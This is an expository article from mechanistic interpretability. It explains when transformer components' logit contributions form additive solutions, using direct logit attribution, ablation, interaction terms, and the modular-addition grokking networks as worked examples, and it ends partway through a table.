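# Additive and non-additive circuits in neural networks

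## How a network's components add up to an answer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Training on examples sets the multipliers in those operations, called weights, so nobody writes down how the network should solve a task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the trained network does it. Much of their work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models.

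A network may solve a task in a chain of steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. It may also use several separate parts that each arrive at a partial answer, and whose outputs add up to the right one. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), a workshop paper released publicly in February 2024, named the second pattern the additive motif. The name can mislead at first, because a transformer always adds the outputs of its parts together, even when it solves a task in a chain.

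### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart had a vocabulary of about 50,000. Given a run of tokens, the model computes one score for every token that could come next. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

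$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than a rival's is about 7.4 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore subtracts the average logit from every logit before measuring anything, so that a contribution counts only if it favours some tokens over others.

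### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector representing the token at that position, and each layer then adds its output to this vector.

A layer consists of a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one (its attention pattern) and copies information from those positions into the current one. The MLP handles each position separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in that position's vector, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result.

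The running sum of all this is the residual stream. If $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, then

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + \sum_h a^{l,h} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m^l$ the output of the MLP layer. Textbooks usually present the heads differently: they stack the heads' results end to end and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions agree. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum in which each head has a block to itself.

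Unrolling the equation from the last layer to the first gives the final stream as the embedding plus the output of every component. A component can be a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron, depending on how finely one cuts. To get the logits, the model multiplies the final stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_y$ for each token. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment,

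$$\ell_y = u_y \cdot \Big(e + \sum_c c\Big) = u_y \cdot e + \sum_c u_y \cdot c,$$

with $e$ for the embedding and $c$ for each component's output. So each component adds its own amount to each logit. This holds for any transformer of the standard design, trained or untrained.

Some newer models depart from that design. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares the plain sum, where every update enters with weight one, with two alternatives. In Attention Residuals, the model learns weights that depend on the content. Hyper-Connections carry several streams side by side and mix them. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified form of Hyper-Connections without the mixing. Each stream is then still a running sum, but with learned weights on what enters it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods do not extend naturally to models with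 several streams. The studies behind the additive motif examined networks with a single stream.

### The final normalisation and direct logit attribution

One more operation stands between the residual stream and the unembedding. LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division by $\sigma$ is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the matrices next to it. These steps therefore still let the components' contributions add up. The division is different because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so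 every component affects the number that divides every other component's output.

The usual remedy is to run the model once on the prompt, record $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant. The contribution of component $c$ to the logit of token $y$ is then

$$\mathrm{DLA}_y(c) = u_y \cdot \frac{(c - \bar{c}) \odot \gamma}{\sigma(z^L)},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean of the entries of $c$ and $\sigma(z^L)$ is the recorded scale of the final stream. This is direct logit attribution. The contributions of the embedding and all the components, plus a constant from $\beta$, add up to the logit. In an example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which takes whole layers as components, the true gap between two sets of tokens is 4.31 logits and the contributions come to 0.04 more than that.

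That the parts sum correctly does not mean that each part is the amount the logit would lose if the component's output were missing. Take the output out, and the scale changes too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they computed the direct logit attribution to the correct next token. They also computed the exact direct effect, subtracting the head's output from the final stream and letting LayerNorm recompute its scale:

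$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(z^L)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(z^L - c)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two numbers differed by 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The team then fine-tuned the model to run with a constant in place of $\sigma$, and the difference fell to zero. The change reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, but it altered their internals somewhat, so the altered GPT-2 is an imperfect substitute for the original.

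An error of half is large for a single head. It matters less when comparing two answers on one prompt, because a change of scale multiplies all the gaps between answers by the same factor (apart from the constant from $\beta$) and cannot by itself reverse which of two tokens a component promotes more. Direct logit attribution is therefore more reliable for identifying which answers a component promotes than for measuring how much the model depends on that component.

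### Composition and circuits

The sum also doesn't show what each component's output depends on. A head in layer 10 computes its output from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 9. When a component uses an earlier component's output, which interpretability researchers call composition, the steps have to happen in order.

The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer has written a record of the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which is the position after the earlier "Mrs", and copies the token there, raising the logit of "Dursley". The second head contributes directly to the logit, but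 it can't locate the right position without the first head's record.

Heads can compose in three ways, because a head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and an earlier head's output can change any of them. Q-composition changes the queries, and K-composition, the kind in the induction head, changes the keys. Both alter the attention pattern, which is computed by matching queries against keys. V-composition changes the values, the information the head copies from the positions it attends to. It leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and two heads composed this way act like a single extra head that moves information twice.

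A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carries out a task. Circuits can contain both direct contributions and composition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The components were features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted features for producing that word's first letter in the right place, and these promoted a feature for producing "DAG". Each of these groups also had a direct connection to the logit of "DAG". To make the contributions add up, the team froze the normalisation scales and attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. The resulting graph therefore omits why each head attended where it did, which is what Q- and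 K-composition determine.

### Ablation and activation patching

One way researchers find out what a model depends on is ablation, in which they remove a component's output, or replace it with an uninformative one, and run the rest of the network. The replacement can be a vector of zeros or the component's average output over many texts. McGrath and colleagues instead used the component's output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts because a single substitute gave noisy results.

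Activation patching uses a second prompt for a more pointed purpose. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and stores a component's output. Next comes a corrupted prompt, say one about the Eiffel Tower, with the stored output in place of the component's own. Baroni and colleagues write the result as

$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{corr}};\, a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{clean}})) - f(x_{\text{corr}}),$$

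where $f$ is usually the gap between two logits, here Italy's and France's. If the gap moves a long way towards Italy, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

Both interventions measure a component's total effect, which includes any resulting changes in what later components do. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect, through the component's own path to the output. The first head in the induction example has a large total effect and almost no direct effect. A component can also have a large direct effect and a small total one, if later components change their output to compensate when it is missing. This is called self-repair.

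A component can affect a model's predictions without favouring any answer. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which affect all logits almost equally. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of three of them with their averages, the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which fits the view that these neurons work by changing LayerNorm's scale.

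### An invented example

This example reuses the Colosseum prompt, with made-up numbers and a vocabulary of only Italy, Rome and Albania. In Chughtai and colleagues' tests, Italy had the highest logit on this prompt, followed by Albania and then Rome. Here, component A responds to "Colosseum" and adds 2 each to the logits for Italy and Rome. Component B responds to "country" and adds 2 each to the logits for Italy and Albania. All other contributions are zero, and the normalisation scale stays fixed.

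| Components present | Italy | Rome | Albania | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 |
| A and B, both doubled | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |

Neither component can answer the question alone, since each leaves Italy tied with one wrong answer. Added together, they put Italy ahead, because both support Italy and no wrong answer gets support from both. Chughtai and colleagues call this constructive interference. Doubling every contribution increases Italy's lead from 2 to 4, and the softmax turns that lead into a probability close to 1, even though the wrong answers' scores also rise. Doubling A without B would leave Italy and Rome still tied, each with a probability just under 0.50.

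The normalisation scale affects the result even in this example. If the outputs of A and B are vectors of equal length at right angles, with nothing else in the stream and a mean of zero, removing B shortens the stream by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. When the normalisation recomputes its scale, A's contributions grow from 2 to about 2.83. Italy's logit therefore falls by about 1.17, whereas direct logit attribution credited B with 2. Italy and Rome are tied in both calculations.

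A different network could give Italy the same probability of 0.96 using two components that act in sequence. Component C adds nothing to any logit but records in the residual stream that the prompt asks for a country. Component D reads this record along with the landmark's name and adds 4 only to Italy's logit. Italy again leads both rivals by 4, so the output probabilities match those of the doubled pair. Direct logit attribution assigns Italy's entire lead to D. But if D adds nothing without the record, ablating C gives each of the three answers a probability of one third.

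Both networks sum their components' outputs, but only the first has two components that each supply part of the answer. Chughtai and colleagues speculated in 2024 that "models in general prefer to solve tasks in an additive manner", meaning that training tends to produce such solutions. Their evidence came from small networks and from the recall of simple facts in a handful of language models, which leaves open whether the pattern holds in other cases.

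## What counts as an additive solution

Every standard transformer adds up its components' outputs, so a definition of the additive motif has to require something more. Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions:

1. Several components contribute directly and independently to the logit of the correct answer, and each contribution is positive after subtracting the average over all answers.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they raise and lower meaningfully different sets of answers.
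3. The contributions interfere constructively on the correct answer, even if a single component would put some other answer first.

The invented Colosseum example, where A supports Italy and Rome and B supports Italy and Albania, meets all three. It also shows why it matters to look at all the answers. Measuring only the gap between Italy and Rome would suggest that A does nothing, because A raises both equally, and measuring only the gap between Italy and Albania would hide B's effect in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on a task where a model completes a sentence with the right name. That work measured the gap between two names, so it did not cover how the model determines that the answer should be a name.

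The words "even if" allow, but don't require, components that would fail alone. The paper's discussion is stricter and describes constructive interference "with each component insufficient alone". Suppose one component adds 3 to Italy and 2 to Rome, while another adds 3 to Italy and 2 to Albania. Either alone would give the right answer, Italy, with a lead of 1, and together they give a lead of 4. This is an additive solution on the looser reading, but on the stricter one it is closer to redundancy, since the model could lose either component and still answer correctly.

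If each part is insufficient on its own, the sum explains how the model gets the answer at all. Otherwise, it may only explain why the model is more confident or less easily disrupted. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contributions of one group of components at a time and found that the model did worse each time, so each group matters. Showing that a group is insufficient would require keeping that group and removing the others.

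### Divisibility by 6

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that classifies whole numbers as divisible by 6 ("true") or not ("false"). One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" for every even number. A separate circuit adds 1 for every multiple of 3. The network also needs a constant bias of 1.5 against "true". The paper describes it as "a -1.5 false logit", which sounds as if the network subtracts 1.5 from "false", but that would make the answer "true" for every number. With the bias subtracted from "true", the margin of "true" over "false" is

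$$m(n) = [n \text{ is even}] + [n \text{ is a multiple of } 3] - 1.5,$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. The margin is +0.5 for 6, −0.5 for both 4 and 9, and −1.5 for 5. Only multiples of 6 get above zero. Neither circuit could do this alone: with the bias in place, the even-number circuit by itself would leave every number at "false", and without the bias it would label 4 as "true".

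A network could also memorise the multiples of 6 up to some limit. One component would add 1 to "true" when the input is on its list, and a bias of −0.5 would make the answer "false" otherwise. The answers would be the same up to the limit, but they would come from a single component. Splitting the list across many neurons, one for each multiple, wouldn't make the solution additive either, because at most one neuron would be active for any given number.

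The example does not fit the conditions perfectly. When the number is 6, both circuits write the same thing, 1 to "true" and nothing to "false". They differ in which numbers activate them, whereas A and B in the Colosseum example differ in which answers they raise on the same prompt. "Different in kind" has to cover both cases. The conditions also describe only how the network arrives at "true". For the number 4, the correct answer is "false", but the even-number circuit pushes toward "true", and the bias alone produces the correct answer.

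### The interaction term

A simple calculation checks whether two effects add up. Let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be some output that depends on two yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 and 0. The interaction term is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

It measures how far the effect of switching both inputs on differs from the sum of their separate effects. If $f$ is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, everything cancels and $I = 0$. If $f$ is AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, then $I = 1$. For OR, which is 1 when at least one input is, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. (Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside language models into AND, OR and ADDER gates, the last being plain sums.)

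In the divisibility network, the two inputs are whether the number is even and whether it is a multiple of 3. The table shows the calculation for the margins and for the softmax probabilities computed from them, first with the original margins and then with every margin multiplied by 10.

| Number | Margin | Probability of "true" | Margin × 10 | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (both) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5 | 0.993 |
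| 4 (even only) | −0.5 | 0.38 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 9 (multiple of 3 only) | −0.5 | 0.38 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 5 (neither) | −1.5 | 0.18 | −15 | 0.0000003 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |

The margins have no interaction before or after they are multiplied by 10. The probabilities have a slight one before the multiplication and behave almost exactly like an AND after it, although the network's answers don't change. If the bias is −0.5 instead of −1.5, the network detects numbers divisible by 2 or by 3. With the margins again multiplied by 10, the interaction in the probabilities is then −0.98, close to that of an OR. Someone who looked only at probabilities would report an AND gate in one network and an OR gate in the other, even though both contain the same two circuits and differ only in the bias.

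### Which scale to measure on

Statisticians know this problem well. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up. In one of their examples, the estimated risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures as for people with neither. On the scale of relative risk, the interaction term is 43.1 − 21.7 − 10.2 + 1 = 12.2, though the departure from a plain sum was not statistically significant. On a logarithmic scale it is about −1.6. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale, and Berrington de González and Cox note that outside knowledge rarely favours one scale over the other.

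A transformer's design favours measuring additivity in logits rather than probabilities. Normalisation aside, a component adds its own amount to the gap between two logits, regardless of what other components have added. It has no comparably simple way to add a fixed amount of probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They therefore regard the logit gap as the natural unit, but note that the argument fails if a component's output depends on the gap already present.

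A related measure is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which *Forbidden Facts* (2023) uses throughout. If one logit rises and the others stay fixed, the log-odds of that answer rise by the same amount. Probabilities and their logarithms flatten near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9999% raises the log-probability by only 0.01, but the log-odds by about 9.2.

Measuring probabilities instead of logit gaps can change what an experiment finds. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probabilities gave more weight to the last token of the subject's name than logit gaps did. Probabilities can also hide a component that lowers an answer whose probability is already near zero. But *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes them as useful for comparing models whose logits have different typical sizes, and for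 distinguishing a change in particular answers from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong loses the most information. If we record only which numbers the divisibility network classifies as "true", we get 1, 0, 0, 0, which is an exact AND. No rescaling can turn that back into a sum, because the three equal values stay equal under any transformation. Probabilities preserve differences that these scores erase, such as 0.007 versus 0.0000003, so converting them to log-odds recovers the margins.

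Even with logits, an answer's lead has to be measured against the same rival in every case. In the Colosseum example, Italy's lead over its strongest rival is 2 when A and B are both present and 0 in every other case, which gives an interaction of 2. Neither its lead over Rome nor its lead over Albania has an interaction. The apparent interaction arises because the strongest rival changes from case to case.

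Adding logits multiplies probabilities. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the softmax of a sum is the product of the separate softmaxes, rescaled to total 1. Researchers call a model that combines predictions this way a product of experts. In the Colosseum example, A and B each give Italy a probability of 0.47, so averaging them would also give 0.47. Multiplying them and rescaling gives 0.79, because each component assigns only 0.06 to the wrong answer that the other supports.

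### XOR and the depth of each contributor

Some tasks defeat any sum of separate effects. XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Its interaction term is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and a threshold, which let the divisibility network compute an AND, is no help here. Suppose the margin is $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, with any bias included in $g$. It must be positive for (1,0) and (0,1), so

$$g(1) + h(0) + g(0) + h(1) > 0.$$

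No additive function $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ can compute XOR by its sign. It would have to be positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). Adding the outputs within either pair gives the same total, $g(0) + g(1) + h(0) + h(1)$, which cannot be both positive and negative. XOR is an example of what Berrington de González and Cox call effect reversal, because switching on $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is 0 and lowers it when $x_2$ is 1. A change of scale cannot remove this reversal.

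A sum can solve XOR if each contributor depends on both inputs. For example, one detector can add 1 for "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" and another can add 1 for "$x_2$ and not $x_1$", with a bias of −0.5. This solves XOR, but at most one detector is active on any input, so the solution resembles the memorised list more than the additive motif. A different pair does show constructive interference. One detector adds 1 if at least one input is on, the other adds 1 if at least one input is off, and the bias is −1.5. Both are active exactly when the inputs differ, and each on its own would be wrong in one of the other two cases.

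How a network combines its contributions is separate from how much computation goes into each one. Each XOR detector needs a non-linear step before the sum, and in principle a contribution could require a long chain of such steps. A network could also store a list of multiples of 6 in one layer, which would be shallow but not additive. Chughtai and colleagues combine the two properties when they speculate that models do comparably well with fewer steps of composition by adding up many shallow circuits. But evidence that contributions add up doesn't by itself show that the circuits behind them are shallow. In their own study, some heads read facts about a landmark that earlier MLP layers had already gathered at the landmark's name.

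Generalised additive models, a standard tool in statistics, combine both restrictions. Such a model predicts an outcome as $a_1(x_1) + a_2(x_2)$, often on a transformed scale such as log-odds. Each function can have any shape but depends on only one input. The divisibility network is a generalised additive model if we take the two divisibility facts as its inputs, but the XOR networks are not.

Statisticians sometimes add terms that read two inputs at once, and the division between separate and joint effects then becomes partly a matter of convention. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for AND and OR. Let $s$ be +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Then

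$$\text{AND} = 0.25 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) - 0.25\,s,$$

$$\text{OR} = 0.75 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.25\,s.$$

AND and OR have identical separate effects, and their joint effects are the same XOR pattern with opposite signs. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the separate effects account for two thirds of the variance of an AND and none of the variance of an XOR. To make the division between separate and joint effects unique, Lengerich and colleagues count as interaction only the variance that no smaller set of inputs can explain. The result depends on how often each combination occurs in the data. If one of the four never occurs, a sum can match any function on the other three, so a test of additivity has to include all four.

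### Copies, cancellation and the choice of component

A zero interaction term isn't enough to establish the motif. Two exact copies of A would add up perfectly and still leave Italy tied with Rome. Chughtai and colleagues exclude this case by requiring components to differ in kind, because a copy only makes the model more confident. They don't say how large the difference must be. They sorted attention heads into types by comparing how much of a head's contribution came from the subject of the prompt with how much came from the words asking for a fact about it. They set the boundary at a ratio of 10 to 1, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

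Contributions can also be negative. A component that lowers Rome's logit by 3 and changes no other logit widens Italy's lead over Rome by 3. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its contribution to Italy after subtracting the average is only 0.00006, so it barely counts under the first condition. Other components lower the correct answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that consistently hurt performance on the task, and warn that a circuit containing half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look complete. Chughtai and colleagues left out several suppressing components when they calculated what share of the correct logit came from each type. Negative contributions don't create interactions, but omitting them from the sum can make the positive ones look more decisive than they are.

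An additive solution can depend mostly on cancellation. Chughtai and colleagues imagine two heads and three possible answers. One head adds 1, 2 and −2 to the three logits, and the other adds 1, −2 and 2. Each head alone gives a wrong answer the highest logit. Together they add 2 to the first answer and nothing to the others, which satisfies even the strict version of the definition. In other contexts only one of the heads is active, and it produces the second or third answer. Two heads can therefore produce any of three answers, an arrangement known as attention head superposition. This raises the question of whether the two heads are separate components. Chughtai and colleagues had hoped to find this arrangement in factual recall, but their results did not support it.

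The choice of component can change the result in real models too. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head in Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, adds 1.43 to the logit of "basketball" and 1.35 to that of "games". Treated as a single component, the head puts the right answer first on its own. But its output is a sum over the positions it copies from, so it can be divided further. The words "plays the sport of" add 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball", which puts the wrong answer first. Jordan's name adds 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which is enough to reverse the order. Divided this way, the head contains a small additive solution, although the two parts may not be fully independent, because earlier layers can move information about Jordan to the later words.

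Merging the two divisibility circuits into one large component would leave no separate outputs to add. Anyone who claims that a model uses an additive solution therefore has to specify the components, whether they are layers, heads, neurons or learned features.

### Is every transformer additive?

Every standard transformer's logits are a sum, but whether a solution counts as additive depends on how many of the terms matter and what they contain. In the chain from the Colosseum example, D depends on C's record and supplies the whole lead, so the solution isn't additive even though the logits are still a sum. The memorised list of multiples fails the conditions in the same way.

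The objection applies more strongly to the wording of the conditions. A large model has hundreds of attention heads, and on almost any prompt some of them will raise the correct logit slightly, each with a different pattern over the other answers. If contributions of any size count, nearly every model will meet the conditions. The definition sets no minimum size, so a convincing case also has to show that the contributions are large enough to affect the answer.

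Independence also needs its own test. We can use the same interaction term, but let its inputs represent whether each component is present or ablated, instead of facts about the prompt. For C and D, Italy's logit is 4 with both present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 4. For A and B, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The test works only if D can respond to the loss of C. Removing only each component's direct path to the logits, with the normalisation fixed, gives an interaction of zero for every pair of components in every transformer. Chughtai and colleagues used this direct-path ablation to keep self-repair out of their measurements. It suits that purpose but can't show whether the components depend on one another. For that they relied on other experiments, such as swapping the outputs of heads between prompts about different subjects.

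### Gating and the final normalisation

One component can also control how much another contributes, which is called gating. If the first component multiplies the second's output by either 0 or 1, the interaction term equals the second's whole contribution. Attention patterns can work this way. Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, but they saw only a handful of such cases among the facts they studied.

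Some neurons gate through the final normalisation. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium that Baroni and colleagues tested are an example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism in GPT-2 Small and reports such neurons in several other models, up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no direct effect on the logits. The neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This increases the stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the gaps between all the logits shrink together.

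To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens, once with LayerNorm free to recompute its scale and once with the scale fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, fixing the scale reduced the effect substantially, in some cases to a small fraction of its size. Direct logit attribution fixes the scale, so it misses most of what these neurons do. They regulate the model's confidence in an answer that other components have selected, and rarely change which token ranks first.

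Ordinary components also affect the scale, but this usually has little effect on how they combine. In the earlier calculation, where only A and B wrote to the stream, Italy's logit was 4 with both present and about 2.83 with either one alone, an interaction of −1.66. If the rest of the stream is about ten times as long as either output, perpendicular to both, and contributes nothing to Italy's logit, the interaction shrinks to −0.02.

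This makes it surprising that direct logit attribution was off by about half for the heads of GPT-2 Small, since one head is a small part of the stream. The reason lies in what the change of scale acts on. Let $z$ be the final stream, $c$ the head's output, $u$ the unembedding vector of the correct token, $\sigma$ the scale with the head present and $\sigma'$ the scale without it. Leaving out the mean and the learned constants, the attribution exceeds the exact direct effect by

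$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\frac{u \cdot (z - c)}{\sigma}.$$

The second factor is what all the other components contribute to that logit. If they contribute 15 and the head contributes 0.10, a 0.4% change in the scale produces an error of 0.06, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.04. If they contribute 30, removing the head raises the logit by 0.02. The error depends more on the rest of the logit than on the head's own contribution, which may be why Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportion between the error and the size of the effect. So in the additive motif, a small positive attribution is weak evidence that a component helps.

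Baroni and colleagues also checked that their correction came from removing LayerNorm and not from the extra training that went with it. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2 Small for the same 300 steps but kept LayerNorm. Its error was 58% (confidence interval 39% to 75%), so the training alone did not help. On text filtered to resemble the model's training data, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token) rose from 2.79 in the original model to 2.88 in the one without LayerNorm. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 8%.

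Making the final sum exact did not make the rest of the network additive. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching that assumes the output changes linearly as a component's activation is swapped for another. They expected LayerNorm to be a main source of the approximation's errors. On 480 prompts that GPT-2 Small had to complete with the right name, the approximation was no more accurate without LayerNorm, which suggests that the errors come from other non-linear parts of the transformer.

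## Modular addition and other group operations in small networks

Chughtai and colleagues cite small networks as earlier cases of the additive motif. The most closely studied of these learned modular addition. Given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, the network has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. This is how hours add on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Researchers know the mathematics of the task completely, and they can check every input because there are only $p^2$ of them.

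### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. To score a possible answer $c$, the network in effect turns back by the angle of $c$ and measures how close the result is to zero. It does this at several frequencies and adds the results:

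$$\ell_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, but for a wrong answer some are high and others low, so they partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues also call this effect constructive interference, a term from wave physics.

### The trained network and its ablations

The main network had $p = 113$, one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It had no LayerNorm, so its components' contributions to the logits add up without freezing a normalisation scale. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

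With $p = 113$ there are 56 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosine. The trained network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Most of the neurons could also be grouped by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The neurons that share a frequency form a natural component, because they affected the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

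Nanda and colleagues then removed or kept these frequencies at different points in the network.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the 10 key sine and cosine directions of the MLP output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those 10 directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the key directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss markedly, while removing any one of the others did not raise it. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each learned to use three or four frequencies, mostly different ones, and the ablations had the same effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes this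 trigonometric procedure as the algorithm that networks learn on the task.

### Two frequencies modulo 6

With $p = 6$ and only the frequencies 3 and 2, each with a weight of 1, the whole calculation fits in a small table. We write $d$ for the remainder of $a+b-c$ after division by 6, so the right answer has $d = 0$.

| $d$ | Frequency 3 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
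| 1 or 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The score from frequency 3 depends only on whether $d$ is even, so the right answer ties with two wrong ones. The score from frequency 2 depends only on whether $d$ is a multiple of 3, so the right answer ties with one wrong one. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2 and the runner-up gets 0.5. This is the divisibility-by-6 network in another form, and it meets even the strict version of the definition, which requires each component to be insufficient alone.

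The example depends on the choice of frequencies. Frequency 1 takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, so it alone is enough to give the right answer the highest value. Ties for the highest value arise only when $k$ and $p$ have a common factor. Since 113 is prime, none of its 56 frequencies produces such a tie.

### Whether one frequency is enough modulo 113

In exact arithmetic, any one of the five key frequencies would let the network answer every question correctly, but only by a tiny margin. The closest wrong answers lie one step away on the circle, where the cosine is lower by just $1 - \cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015.

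For frequency 14, those neighbours are the answers with $d = 8$ and $d = 105$, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of 113, a full turn. Nanda and colleagues use this case to explain why the network adds frequencies together. At $d = 8$ the cosine is 0.998 for frequency 14 but −0.990 for frequency 35, so their sum is close to zero. The answer at $d = 16$ is harder to rule out because both cosines are high there (0.994 and 0.961). Adding frequency 52 lowers the sum, since its cosine there is −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56).

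The next table gives the lead over the strongest wrong answer as frequencies are added, each with a weight of 1.

| Frequencies | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
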